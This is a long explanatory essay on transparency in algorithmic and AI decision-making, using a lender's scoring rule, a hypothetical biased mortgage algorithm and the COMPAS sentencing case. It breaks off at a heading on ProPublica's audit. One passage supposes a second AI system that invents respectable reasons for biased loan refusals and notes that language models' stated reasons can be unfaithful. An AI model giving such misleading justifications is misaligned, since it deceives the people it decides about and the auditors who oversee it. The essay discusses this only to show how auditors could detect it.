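# Transparency principles for AI systems: what it means for a machine's reasoning to be open to human inspection

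## What it means for a machine's decision to be transparent

The principle of transparency in artificial intelligence is that people should be able to find out how an automated system reaches its results and how good those results are. It applies to systems that score borrowers, sort job applications, flag welfare claims for investigation, or write text and software. Most people who write rules for AI endorse the principle but mean different things by it, so a system can satisfy one person and be no use to another. A regulator may want documents on how a company built its system. A refused applicant wants the reason for the refusal, an engineer wants to trace a fault, and a statistician may be content with the error rates.

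The idea goes back to the 1970s, when automated scoring of consumer credit spread. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden asked that AI programs be "intelligible and explicit". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reprints the passage in its *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Common accounts trace the phrase "algorithmic transparency" to a 2016 article by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska on algorithms in digital journalism. The principle then spread through official guidelines. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability. This agreement is partly due to the breadth of the word. Jobin's group counted interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing" as related terms,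 according to the PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists transparency among the values shared by the EU, the OECD and the UK.

### Algorithms, trained models and opacity

An algorithm is a finite set of steps for solving a problem. Imagine a lender that uses this one:

score = 2 × years in current job − 3 × missed payments; approve the loan if the score is at least 4.

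An applicant with five years in the job and three missed payments scores 10 − 9 = 1, and the lender refuses the loan. With two missed payments, the same applicant would score 10 − 6 = 4 and get the loan.

A person could have written that rule. In machine learning, a computer finds the numbers. The lender would supply records of past loans, and a learning algorithm would adjust the 2, the 3 and the 4 until the rule separated borrowers who repaid from borrowers who defaulted as well as it could. The adjustable numbers are parameters, and the finished rule is a trained model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system therefore contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Engineers can know every detail of the learning algorithm and still be unable to understand the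 rule it produced.

The lender's rule has roughly the form of a perceptron, an early and very simple neural network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Modern networks connect thousands of such units, or many more, in layers and use more complicated arithmetic. Anyone with access to the parameters could in principle follow one applicant's data through every unit, but after working through this long list of multiplications, they still wouldn't know why the network rejected the applicant.

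Opacity is the lack of transparency. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) describes three causes, drawn from the work of the researcher Jenna Burrell. The owner may keep a system secret to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming it, the reader may lack the technical skill to follow it, or the system may be so large and work so differently from human reasoning that even experts cannot follow it. A court order can end secrecy, and a good teacher or an independent expert can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about the third cause. Anyone who can multiply would understand the lender's rule if it were published, but a large neural network would be about as hard to understand after a company published its parameters as before.

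The scale that makes a system opaque can itself be a choice. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, distinguishes the opacity of complex systems from the opacity that companies create on purpose for proprietary reasons. The distinction is less clear in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which argues that decision-makers choose which kind of algorithm to use, and that an opaque one often performs only slightly better than an explainable one, so an organisation that would rather not answer for its decisions has a motive to pick the opaque one. Ostmann and Dorobantu, in *AI in Financial Services* (2021), likewise hold that interpretable models can match the accuracy of uninterpretable ones in many settings. That is plausible for tasks like credit scoring, where the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person, but it helps much less with language models, since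 nobody has a short, readable program that does the same work.

### Transparent to whom, and for what purpose

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything that matters for knowing how it works. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer and clear to its developer.

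Hayes and colleagues define transparency as a relation between a thing (X), an audience (A) and a purpose (P). X is transparent to A when some relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P. "The system is transparent" is therefore an incomplete statement, because it leaves out the audience and the purpose.

Each condition can fail separately. If the lender never recorded why it set the threshold at 4, the information is not available. If it recorded the reason but will not release it, applicants have no access to it, and hiding it in a footnote has nearly the same effect. If the lender sends a refused applicant forty pages of statistics, the applicant has access to the information but probably does not understand it. A clear account of the lender's data security would be understandable but irrelevant to the refusal.

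For these reasons Hayes and colleagues separate transparency from openness, which they treat as an attitude of people and organisations. An open organisation can release so much unsorted material that outsiders learn nothing, and a secretive one can become more transparent against its will, as the US National Security Agency did when Edward Snowden leaked documents about its surveillance. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* (2018) that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, applied the same idea in a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The project's "transparency matrix" is a grid that sets types of information against types of people. It is drawn up afresh for each use of AI, so that a firm has to decide who should get what and why.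 Accounts of transparency differ on why any of these people deserve an answer.

### Process and outcome

Process transparency is openness about how a result came about. Outcome transparency is openness about a system's results, error rates and effects on different groups.

The word "process" is confusing here because writers use it for two things. The development process is the set of choices about data, goals, methods and tests that people or machines made in building the system. The computation is the series of steps the finished system takes from one input to one output. In the lender's case, the computation is the subtraction 10 − 9 = 1, while the development process includes the decision to consider missed payments, the past loans that someone studied, and the name of the manager who approved the threshold.

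The FCA's process-related information covers how a system is developed and used, while its inner workings come under a separate heading, model transparency. *AI in Financial Services* likewise defines process transparency as covering everything about design, development and deployment "apart from the system's logic". Creel, however, uses "access to the process by which the result was produced" to mean access to the computation, which those two documents leave out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* places the model's workings under *outcome*, on the grounds that explaining a particular outcome requires explaining how the model turned inputs into it. A company could therefore publish its data sources, its test plan and the minutes of its ethics board, justifiably call this process transparency, and reveal nothing about how its system decides.

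A division by object avoids some of the confusion. *Transparency of What?* distinguishes four forms:

- Use transparency discloses an algorithm's goals and uses. Applicants learn that a formula decides on their loans, and what the lender wants from it.
- Data transparency covers the sources, processing and quality of data, such as where the lender gets its records of missed payments.
- Model transparency explains how the model functions. Here that is the formula itself.
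- Decision transparency gives the rationale for a single decision: five years, three missed payments, a score of 1.

Error rates have no obvious place among the four, which is a reason to keep outcome transparency as a category of its own.

### Three levels at which a person can know a computation

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and input data. *Contextual Trust* (2023) matches each kind to something a person could ask for about an AI model. A mathematical description or pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) would show the algorithm, documented source code would show the structure, and logs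 would show the run.

The lender's rule shows why the levels matter. Suppose the lender publishes the formula, and an applicant with five years and two missed payments works out a score of 4 and expects a loan. The program refuses because the programmer typed "greater than 4" where the rule has "at least 4". The published algorithm is correct, so only someone who understands the code will find the mistake. Now suppose the formula and the code are both correct, but the credit bureau recorded one late payment twice. The program receives a count of three missed payments, computes a score of 1 and refuses. Somebody has to see the data used in that run to find this error, which is why *AI in Financial Services* insists that a full explanation of a rejected loan needs the values the system used as well as its logic.

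Creel's own cases come from science. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. Creel argues that transparency at one level does not guarantee transparency at another. Humphreys had hoped that breaking a program into steps that a person can examine would yield an understanding of the whole. Creel replies that anyone can trace a program's execution given enough time, but that a long program may take more than a human lifetime, and that even a complete trace may not show how the steps combine to produce the result. In the neural network above, for example, the learned rule stays obscure even though the learning algorithm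 is known and the arithmetic is visible.

Researchers have two common ways around this problem, and both have limits. One is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced after the fact. The program LIME, for example, takes a single decision by a complex classifier, fits a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases, and reports the few factors that weigh most. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and no fatigue. Doctors can use that list, but the classifier did not use such a list to reach its decision, so the explanation may have low faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

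The other approach is to probe the trained network itself. Google researchers did this with a network that recognised objects in photographs. They started with an image of random noise and repeatedly altered it so that the network rated it as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel thinks it unlikely that they would have discovered this from the record of successful identifications, because the arm and the dumbbell appeared together in the photographs and the network's answers were right.

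### What the rule shows and what only the results show

In the dumbbell case, inspection revealed something that good results had concealed. The lender's rule can be examined through both inspection and results, once some results are available. Suppose the lender grants loans to 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores and waits to see who repays. If it lent only to those its rule approves, it would never learn whether the others would have repaid. The figures are invented.

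| Age group | Applicants | Rule would approve | Of those, repaid | Rule would refuse | Of those, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 400 | 120 | 108 | 280 | 192 |
| 30 and over | 600 | 480 | 432 | 120 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 400 | 240 |

The rule sorts 700 people correctly: the 540 it would approve who repaid and the 160 it would refuse who defaulted. By one measure, it treats the two age groups equally, since nine in ten of the people it would approve in each group repaid. But among all applicants who repaid, it would have refused 192 of the 300 under 30 (64%) and 48 of the 480 older ones (10%).

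Nobody could get these numbers by reading the formula. A careful reader would notice that it rewards long service, which young people cannot have, and would suspect a problem, but the size of the problem depends on who applies and how they repay, and neither fact is in the formula.

The table is of little use to the applicant with five years in the job and three missed payments. From the formula, that person can work out that one fewer missed payment, or another year and a half in the job, would have changed the decision. The table also doesn't show whether the lender takes age into account directly, since a rule with an outright penalty for applicants under 30 could produce the same figures.

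A thousand results also cover only the people who happened to apply. By the formula, someone with 40 years in the same job and 25 missed payments scores 80 − 75 = 5 and gets the loan. The results could not reveal this foolish decision if no such person was in the experiment. MIRI's general view is that testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and that being able to inspect it permits further checks. Those checks can cover every possible applicant when the system is two inputs and one inequality, but usually not when it is a large neural network, so people then have to rely more on the results.

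Other questions about the lender can be answered only from a record of how the rule was developed, if one was kept. These include why the rule counts years in the job and ignores income, who decided that one missed payment should cancel out eighteen months of steady work, and whether anyone tested a different figure.

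## A refused mortgage and the competing accounts of transparency

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Given ten genuine applications that a panel of human judges considers equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

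All of this evidence comes from results and doesn't reveal the cause. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may find it nearly impossible to work out how race affects the decisions. If it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of readable questions, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who come from poor areas.

An address can stand in for race. Suppose that 70% of the bank's black applicants and 20% of its white applicants once lived in such an area, and that the algorithm refuses everyone who did and approves everyone else. It will approve 30% of the black applicants and 80% of the white ones, although nobody ever told it anyone's race. (These figures are invented, as are the later ones about the bank.)

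Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that such algorithms should be "transparent to inspection". Other philosophers think the bank should disclose something else, and some of them doubt that the auditor's discovery settles much.

### Inspecting the computation

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that when a machine takes over work that people used to do for other people, it inherits the social requirements of that work. Applicants expect somebody at a bank to be able to find out why it turned them down, so a bank that automates the decision should choose a system whose computation an auditor can read. They also want algorithms to be predictable, because people can plan only if they know roughly how they will be treated, which is also why judges follow precedent. They want algorithms to resist manipulation and a person to answer for failures. Giving an official the right to override the machine may not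 provide such a person, since an official who would be blamed for a bad override has a motive to accept the machine's recommendation.

Suppose the auditor does find the address. The bank could answer that the system exists to predict default, and that people from poor areas default more often, perhaps because they have less family money to fall back on. Where past injustice has left one racial group with less wealth, almost any accurate forecast of repayment will correlate with race, and a readable model will learn the correlation from the loan records as easily as an opaque one. To decide whether the bank may use the address, the auditor needs a standard of fairness, which the decision tree doesn't contain. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries about who will supply that standard, because few applicants can interpret technical disclosures. They depend on experts, who often work for the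 companies that build these systems and end up deciding what counts as bias.

A defender of inspection can reply that the auditor has learned which input to remove or investigate, which no table of approval rates shows. Without that knowledge, the bank could only keep retraining its model and measuring again. This is a good argument that inspection helps with repair, but someone still has to decide that the rule needs repairing.

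### Publishing the goal and the evidence

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, look for that standard in the choices people made when they designed the system. One can explain a chair by saying that its designer wanted it to be stable and comfortable, and they think the public can understand an algorithm in the same way, by its purpose. Under design publicity the bank would disclose four things:

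- Value transparency covers the goal and its limits. The bank might say that it wants to profit by lending to people who will repay, and that it wants to avoid racial discrimination.
- Translation transparency covers how the bank turned those aims into quantities. "Will repay" could mean no missed payment in three years, or no default over the life of the loan. "No discrimination" could mean equal approval rates or equal error rates, and a system often cannot satisfy every such definition at once.
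- Performance transparency covers how the bank tested the system, on what data, and how far it achieved each aim.
- Consistency transparency is proof that the same rule decided every case. Loi and colleagues think such a proof is technically feasible even when nobody can read the rule.

Each disclosure gives critics something to dispute. In one example, the vendor of a face recognition system for a stadium announces that it counts admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could object at once, which they couldn't do if the vendor had published only an accuracy figure.

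In the mortgage case, a measure comparing error rates by race would probably have exposed the problem before anyone sued, if the bank had chosen one. The steady fall in approvals may also mean that the bank kept retraining its model. Loi and colleagues consider a changing rule a problem in high-stakes decisions, and would require the bank to announce each change and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

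Loi and colleagues also have an answer for the applicant who would have repaid. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions that officials administer impartially. They treat the algorithm as such an institution. On this view, every refusal is just, even a mistaken one, if the algorithm's aims are acceptable, it achieves them well enough and the bank applies it to everyone. Mistakes are unavoidable because repayment depends partly on people's free choices, and because some of the information that would improve the forecast is too costly or too private to collect. Making an exception for one applicant would be like suspending a lottery for scarce hospital treatment when the head physician's son falls ill.

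This reasoning is sound for a lottery, where everyone has the same chance, but weaker for a bank whose mistakes fall mostly on one group. In the bank's case, it depends entirely on the bank having chosen the right fairness measure at the translation stage. Loi and colleagues accept that this choice is open to dispute, and claim only that publication lets people dispute and revise it.

The account also largely leaves out the people who work around the algorithm. Value-based transparency is an attempt to include them while keeping the emphasis on evidence. Its supporters object first to describing how a system was developed without giving results. In April 2024 Amsterdam's public register of algorithms had an entry on a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Under "performance", the entry explained why a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, suited the task and how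 the developers had guarded against fitting it too closely to past data, but it gave no accuracy figure. The same text could describe a system that is right 60% or 99% of the time. The mortgage bank's defence, "we removed race from the data", has the same fault because it describes a precaution but not whether it worked.

Supporters of the value-based account also object to reporting only an algorithm's outcomes. Loan officers may ignore its advice, so its error rates may differ from the bank's. Psychologists have also found since the 1970s that people judge a procedure partly by whether they could present their side. Lee and colleagues (2019) explained to groups of people how an algorithm would divide goods among them, and the explanation did not make the division seem fairer. It did seem fairer when the groups could discuss and change it, even though 80% of them changed nothing. This could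 mean that people value having a say, or that the discussion convinced them the algorithm's division was the best available.

Under this account, the bank would list the values it considered, define each one and turn it into a measurable requirement. It would then report the results over time and explain which values it gave up when they conflicted. For fairness, it could report wrongful refusals by race, both in the algorithm's recommendations and in the loan officers' final decisions. For applicants' ability to contest a refusal, it could report how many people appealed, how many succeeded and how the delay harmed them.

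But the bank writes the list and could leave off anything embarrassing. The reply is that the law sets a minimum, and journalists and auditors can see what a published list leaves out. That seems right for well-known values such as privacy. But a harm that nobody outside the bank has thought of would stay off the list and go unmeasured.

### What the bank owes the applicant and the public

So far the rejected applicant has received only general information about the system. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to each person they decide about. These include epistemic duties about what they believe and on what grounds, and practical duties about how they act on those beliefs. They argue that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, and that a violation is a strong reason not to use the system.

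On this view, the bank may have wronged the applicant before the question of disclosure comes up. If it cannot tell whether its algorithm weighed the applicant's income or a childhood address, it has little basis for claiming that it considered the application properly. It would have to find out what its system takes into account or use a different system. What it could tell the applicant would depend on what it then knew.

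Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises a practical difficulty for the view that individuals are owed such an account. The explanations they have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, add that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary or poorly targeted as well as unfeasible. A duty of consideration can survive both criticisms, because it binds the bank whether or not the applicant receives an explanation. If nobody can find out what an opaque system took into account, that is a reason to avoid using it for mortgages. But a bank that gave up a more accurate system to honour this duty would refuse more people who could have repaid, and they would have a complaint too.

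*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) bases the applicant's claim on the ability to plan. It calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. A causal explanation identifies something that would have changed the result if it had been different. If better references would have got a candidate the job, all else equal, then the poor references explain the rejection. Even an accurate and fair system can therefore harm people by hiding what they could do to get a different decision. On this account, the bank would tell people which facts count, ideally before they apply. This would be of limited use to the applicant in the scenario, who can't change where they grew up, though it might save them from applying to a second bank with the same rule.

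Pamuk is wary of explanations that tell people what to change. They help a person get what they want, but they also give the institution power over how that person lives. Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents to move house or give up alcohol if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. Loi and colleagues similarly worry that an applicant who learns that a different address would have secured the loan still won't know why the bank judges people by address at all. Such explanations can also mislead by showing that a decision depended on race without showing that the designers had included race to make the error rates more equal.

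Pamuk proposes instead that institutions justify the whole system to the public. An institution could justify five things: the decision in a single case, the rule, the target the system optimises, how developers trained it to reach that target, and the effects on society. Most explanations concern the single case or the rule. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three, because people can discuss them without understanding the model and they show who gained and who lost. Since the government acts in citizens' name, citizens would then judge these justifications by standards they settle politically.

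During the Covid-19 pandemic the British government cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places, and used an algorithm to predict the grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling each student how to improve their prediction would have been useless, but the government explained that it had designed the system to limit grade inflation and keep each year's results close to past averages. People could then connect those choices to the students who had suffered from them. After protests two senior officials resigned, although Pamuk judges that the algorithm had broken no law.

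Pamuk contrasts this with a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk of child maltreatment. The county was unusually open about the tool. It released data, explained its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. But the argument stayed among experts, and researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. Officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that would have reached the families most affected.

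The mortgage lender is a private company, so this account fits it less well. Its customers are not its principals, and they can go elsewhere. A legislature or regulator could still demand that it justify itself in the same way, by explaining why it optimises repayment, how it trained the system, and what the system has done to black neighbourhoods. A harder problem is that a majority may be content with a system that burdens a minority. Pamuk leaves rights violations to the courts and admits that public justification only works where there are critical citizens and effective ways to punish officials. The applicant has already gone to court, and would need evidence there about the algorithm as well as the bank's aims.

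### When the route to a decision and the reasons for it come apart

Defenders of justifiability think that all the usual arguments for transparency actually support justifiability, which is a system's ability to show people why its decision is correct.

1. A decision is correct when it meets the standards that suit its context. A treatment should serve the patient's interests and priorities, and a loan decision should reflect, among other things, whether the applicant can repay.
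2. Trained models rarely work with these features directly. They use proxies, such as an address, that happen to correlate with them.
3. A full account of the computation therefore reveals which proxies the model used and how it weighed them. It does not reveal whether the features that make a decision correct are present.
4. People who want to rely on a decision, challenge it or plan around it need to know whether it is correct and why.
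5. So they need the reasons that make it correct, and it doesn't matter whether those reasons played any part in the computation.

The mortgage case illustrates the third step. Suppose an algorithm refuses two applicants because they grew up on the same street. The first already has so much debt that no sensible lender would lend them more, while the second has a steady income and savings. The algorithm ran the same computation for both, but only the first refusal was correct.

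Knowledge of the computation could even do harm. In a medical example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would spoil his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and to his idea of a life worth living. His doctor has overlooked the importance of food and prefers chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with several of the reasons palliative care is right for him. Dave and his doctor may reject this good advice if they learn only that ethnicity influenced it. An explanation of why palliative care suits Dave's priorities would let the doctor see the oversight.

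The fourth step is more doubtful. The applicant who sues the bank may object to being judged by race even if the refusal was financially sensible. Defenders of justifiability answer that fairness depends on the human decision and the standards people apply in making it. They imagine a banker who refuses everyone with a credit score below 700, on the advice of an algorithm that lists this as the reason. The algorithm actually uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants, but by chance no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. The defenders call the banker's procedure fair and add that the banker would notice the discrepancy if an Indian applicant scored 705. This is hard to accept, because the procedure had a fault that would have harmed the next such applicant unless the banker was paying attention, and inspecting the algorithm would have revealed it before anyone was harmed.

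A bank that followed this account would add a second AI system that writes an argument for each recommendation. A loan officer would check the argument, and a refused applicant would receive it. The second system might invent respectable reasons for biased decisions. Suppose the bank tells a black applicant with a credit score of 680 that it requires 720, but refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so an officer who sees one case at a time would not notice the bias. To detect it, auditors should compare the arguments across cases, where the two thresholds would contradict each other.

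That would work in this example, but a more flexible writer could avoid the contradiction. It could cite one applicant's credit score, another's short time in a job and a third's small deposit, without ever stating a threshold that applied to anyone else. Auditors would then have to test each reason as a general rule, for example by checking whether the bank also refused white applicants with equally small deposits. They would find the bias in the record of decisions, using the written arguments only to decide which comparisons to make.

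Even without bias, the account relies on readers who can tell a sound argument from one that merely seems plausible. Its defenders reply that a sound argument is still a good reason, even if some readers cannot distinguish it from a bad one. They add that bad arguments should be rare, because a bank can have a system that is both reliable and justifiable. They also argue that people find faults in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, which is why journals use peer review. Finally, they expect arguments for wrong decisions to contain more mistakes, because such arguments must get some fact or inference wrong.

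How good does the reader have to be? Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of bad arguments that the loan officer catches, and *w* the share of sound arguments that the officer wrongly rejects. If the officer reverses every recommendation whose argument fails to convince, the share of correct final decisions is

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

An officer who reviews the system's arguments makes more correct decisions than the system alone only if *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases the system gets right, *c* is the share of bad arguments the officer catches, and *w* is the share of sound arguments the officer rejects. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100. An officer who catches half the bad arguments and rejects a tenth of the sound ones corrects ten decisions and spoils eight, for a total of 82 correct. An officer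 who rejects as many sound arguments but catches only three in ten bad ones corrects six and spoils eight, for a total of 78, which is worse than accepting every decision the system makes. If the system is right in 99 cases out of 100, an officer who rejects even 2% of sound arguments spoils more decisions than they correct, even if they catch every bad argument.

So the better the system, the harder it is for readers to improve on it by judging its arguments. Eloquent writing makes this harder still because it lowers *c*. The defenders are right that an argument can be sound even when readers cannot recognise that it is, but such an argument does not help the person who has to decide. Justifiability still works for claims that people can check independently, such as an income or a credit score on file. It works much less well for claims about what is reasonable or likely, and a repayment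 forecast is largely such a claim. The reasons a language model states can also be unfaithful, which is a further problem if the argument claims to describe the computation.

### Relying on results without seeing the computation

Reliabilists would have the bank show that its system is usually right. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) proposes that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the computation. Durán thinks it would be circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

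Durán asks for much more than a high accuracy score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had learned something about those photographs. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it to the shape of a person's mouth.

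Durán therefore sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and tests against independent data. The second is scientific practice, which covers whether the developers drew on expert knowledge and established theory. The third is social, and includes debate, replication and criticism by other researchers. The mortgage bank would publish its test results, name the lending experts it had consulted, and let outsiders repeat the tests. These steps would open the results and the development process to inspection, so reliabilism gives up transparency only about the computation.

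Medicine provides the strongest case for relying on an AI system's measured performance without an explanation of how it works. In a hypothetical trial, 100,000 women are randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists who use AI find 80% of cancers at screening, radiologists without it find 70%, and both groups raise the same number of false alarms. A woman choosing between the two kinds of screening can use these figures without knowing what the AI detects in an image. If a hospital insisted on a system it could explain, and that system missed more tumours, some women would be diagnosed later.

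Such a trial is hard to extend to the mortgage for two reasons. Most cancers that screening misses eventually become apparent, so researchers can count the failures in both groups, but a bank can count its wrongful refusals only if, like the lender in the earlier example, it also lends to people its rule would refuse. Also, everyone agrees that screening should find cancer, whereas people disagree about what makes a way of choosing borrowers fair.

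A system that is right "most of the time" can also be wrong much more often for a minority. If a bank's system is right about 95% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants, and black applicants make up a tenth of the total, it is right 91.5% of the time overall. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark its advice matched local doctors' best judgement in only a fraction of cases. A bank that defends its system on reliabilist grounds would have to show that it is reliable for each group of applicants. It could do that without opening the model, since error rates by group would reveal any gap.

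Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, challenges reliabilism by its own standard of accuracy, asking whether accurate systems lead to accurate decisions. In many high-stakes settings a person makes the final choice, and people are bad at knowing when to follow a machine. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with or without help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They got 55.5% right without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also trust the machine too much. Among 181 professional recruiters who assessed job candidates, those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort on the task.

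A reliabilist can answer that the bank should test the loan officers and the algorithm together. The imagined screening trial does this, since its figures are for radiologists working with AI, not the AI alone. This answer deals with the experiments, but it sets a much more demanding standard of evidence, because a bank could no longer rely on a vendor's accuracy figures.

Buijsman also points out that reliabilism may concern either whether the bank is entitled to believe a prediction or whether it is entitled to act on it. Evidence of reliability could support the belief that an applicant will probably default without settling whether the bank may refuse a mortgage because of where the applicant grew up. Buijsman proposes that a person must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system, which may support that person's judgement but should not largely replace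 it. For example, a loan officer could let the algorithm flag applications for a closer look and then decide on grounds the officer can state. This approach loses some accuracy whenever the machine is right for reasons nobody can find, which could be serious in breast screening.

### Where the accounts agree

Hiding race from the algorithm would not be an adequate defense for the bank under any of these accounts. It describes how the algorithm was developed, but the bank offered it as proof about outcomes it hadn't examined. Wu and Zhang similarly claimed that their data and methods kept human bias out. Durán, who has the least interest of anyone discussed here in opening the computation to inspection, rejects their claim.

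They also agree that a system can be accurate but unacceptable, or readable but unfair. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want transparency alongside predictability and responsibility, and Durán wants expert knowledge and outside criticism alongside accuracy. Supporters of design publicity, the value-based account and public justification all want the bank to state what it was trying to achieve, because no one can judge error rates or a decision tree without knowing that. Defenders of justifiability see no need to look inside the algorithm, but even they want auditors to check regularly whether the bank's reasons are consistent from one applicant to the next. In the mortgage case, auditors would compare how the bank treats similar applicants of different races, as the test with ten applications did.

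## The COMPAS risk score: judging a secret algorithm by its results

In 2016 a court and a news organisation each had to judge COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) without seeing its formula. The algorithm estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, built it and supplies it to American states and counties. Officials use it to decide whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise people on probation, and what treatment to offer them.

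COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and answers from an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10: risk before trial, risk of any new crime and risk of a violent crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are based on how groups of similar people have behaved, so a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

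### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

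Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation, that a score based on group data could not support an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. Northpointe regarded the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how the formula weighted each factor. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

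The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. The justices reasoned that Loomis could see his scores, check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court did not establish which side was right, but held that using gender made the scores more accurate.

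The ruling did limit what judges may do. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
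- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

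A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. The requirement for independent reasons has a similar weakness. Northpointe's guide explains that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both a long record and a high score may be counting the same arrests twice, and cannot correct for this without knowing the weights.

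Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

### ProPublica's audit

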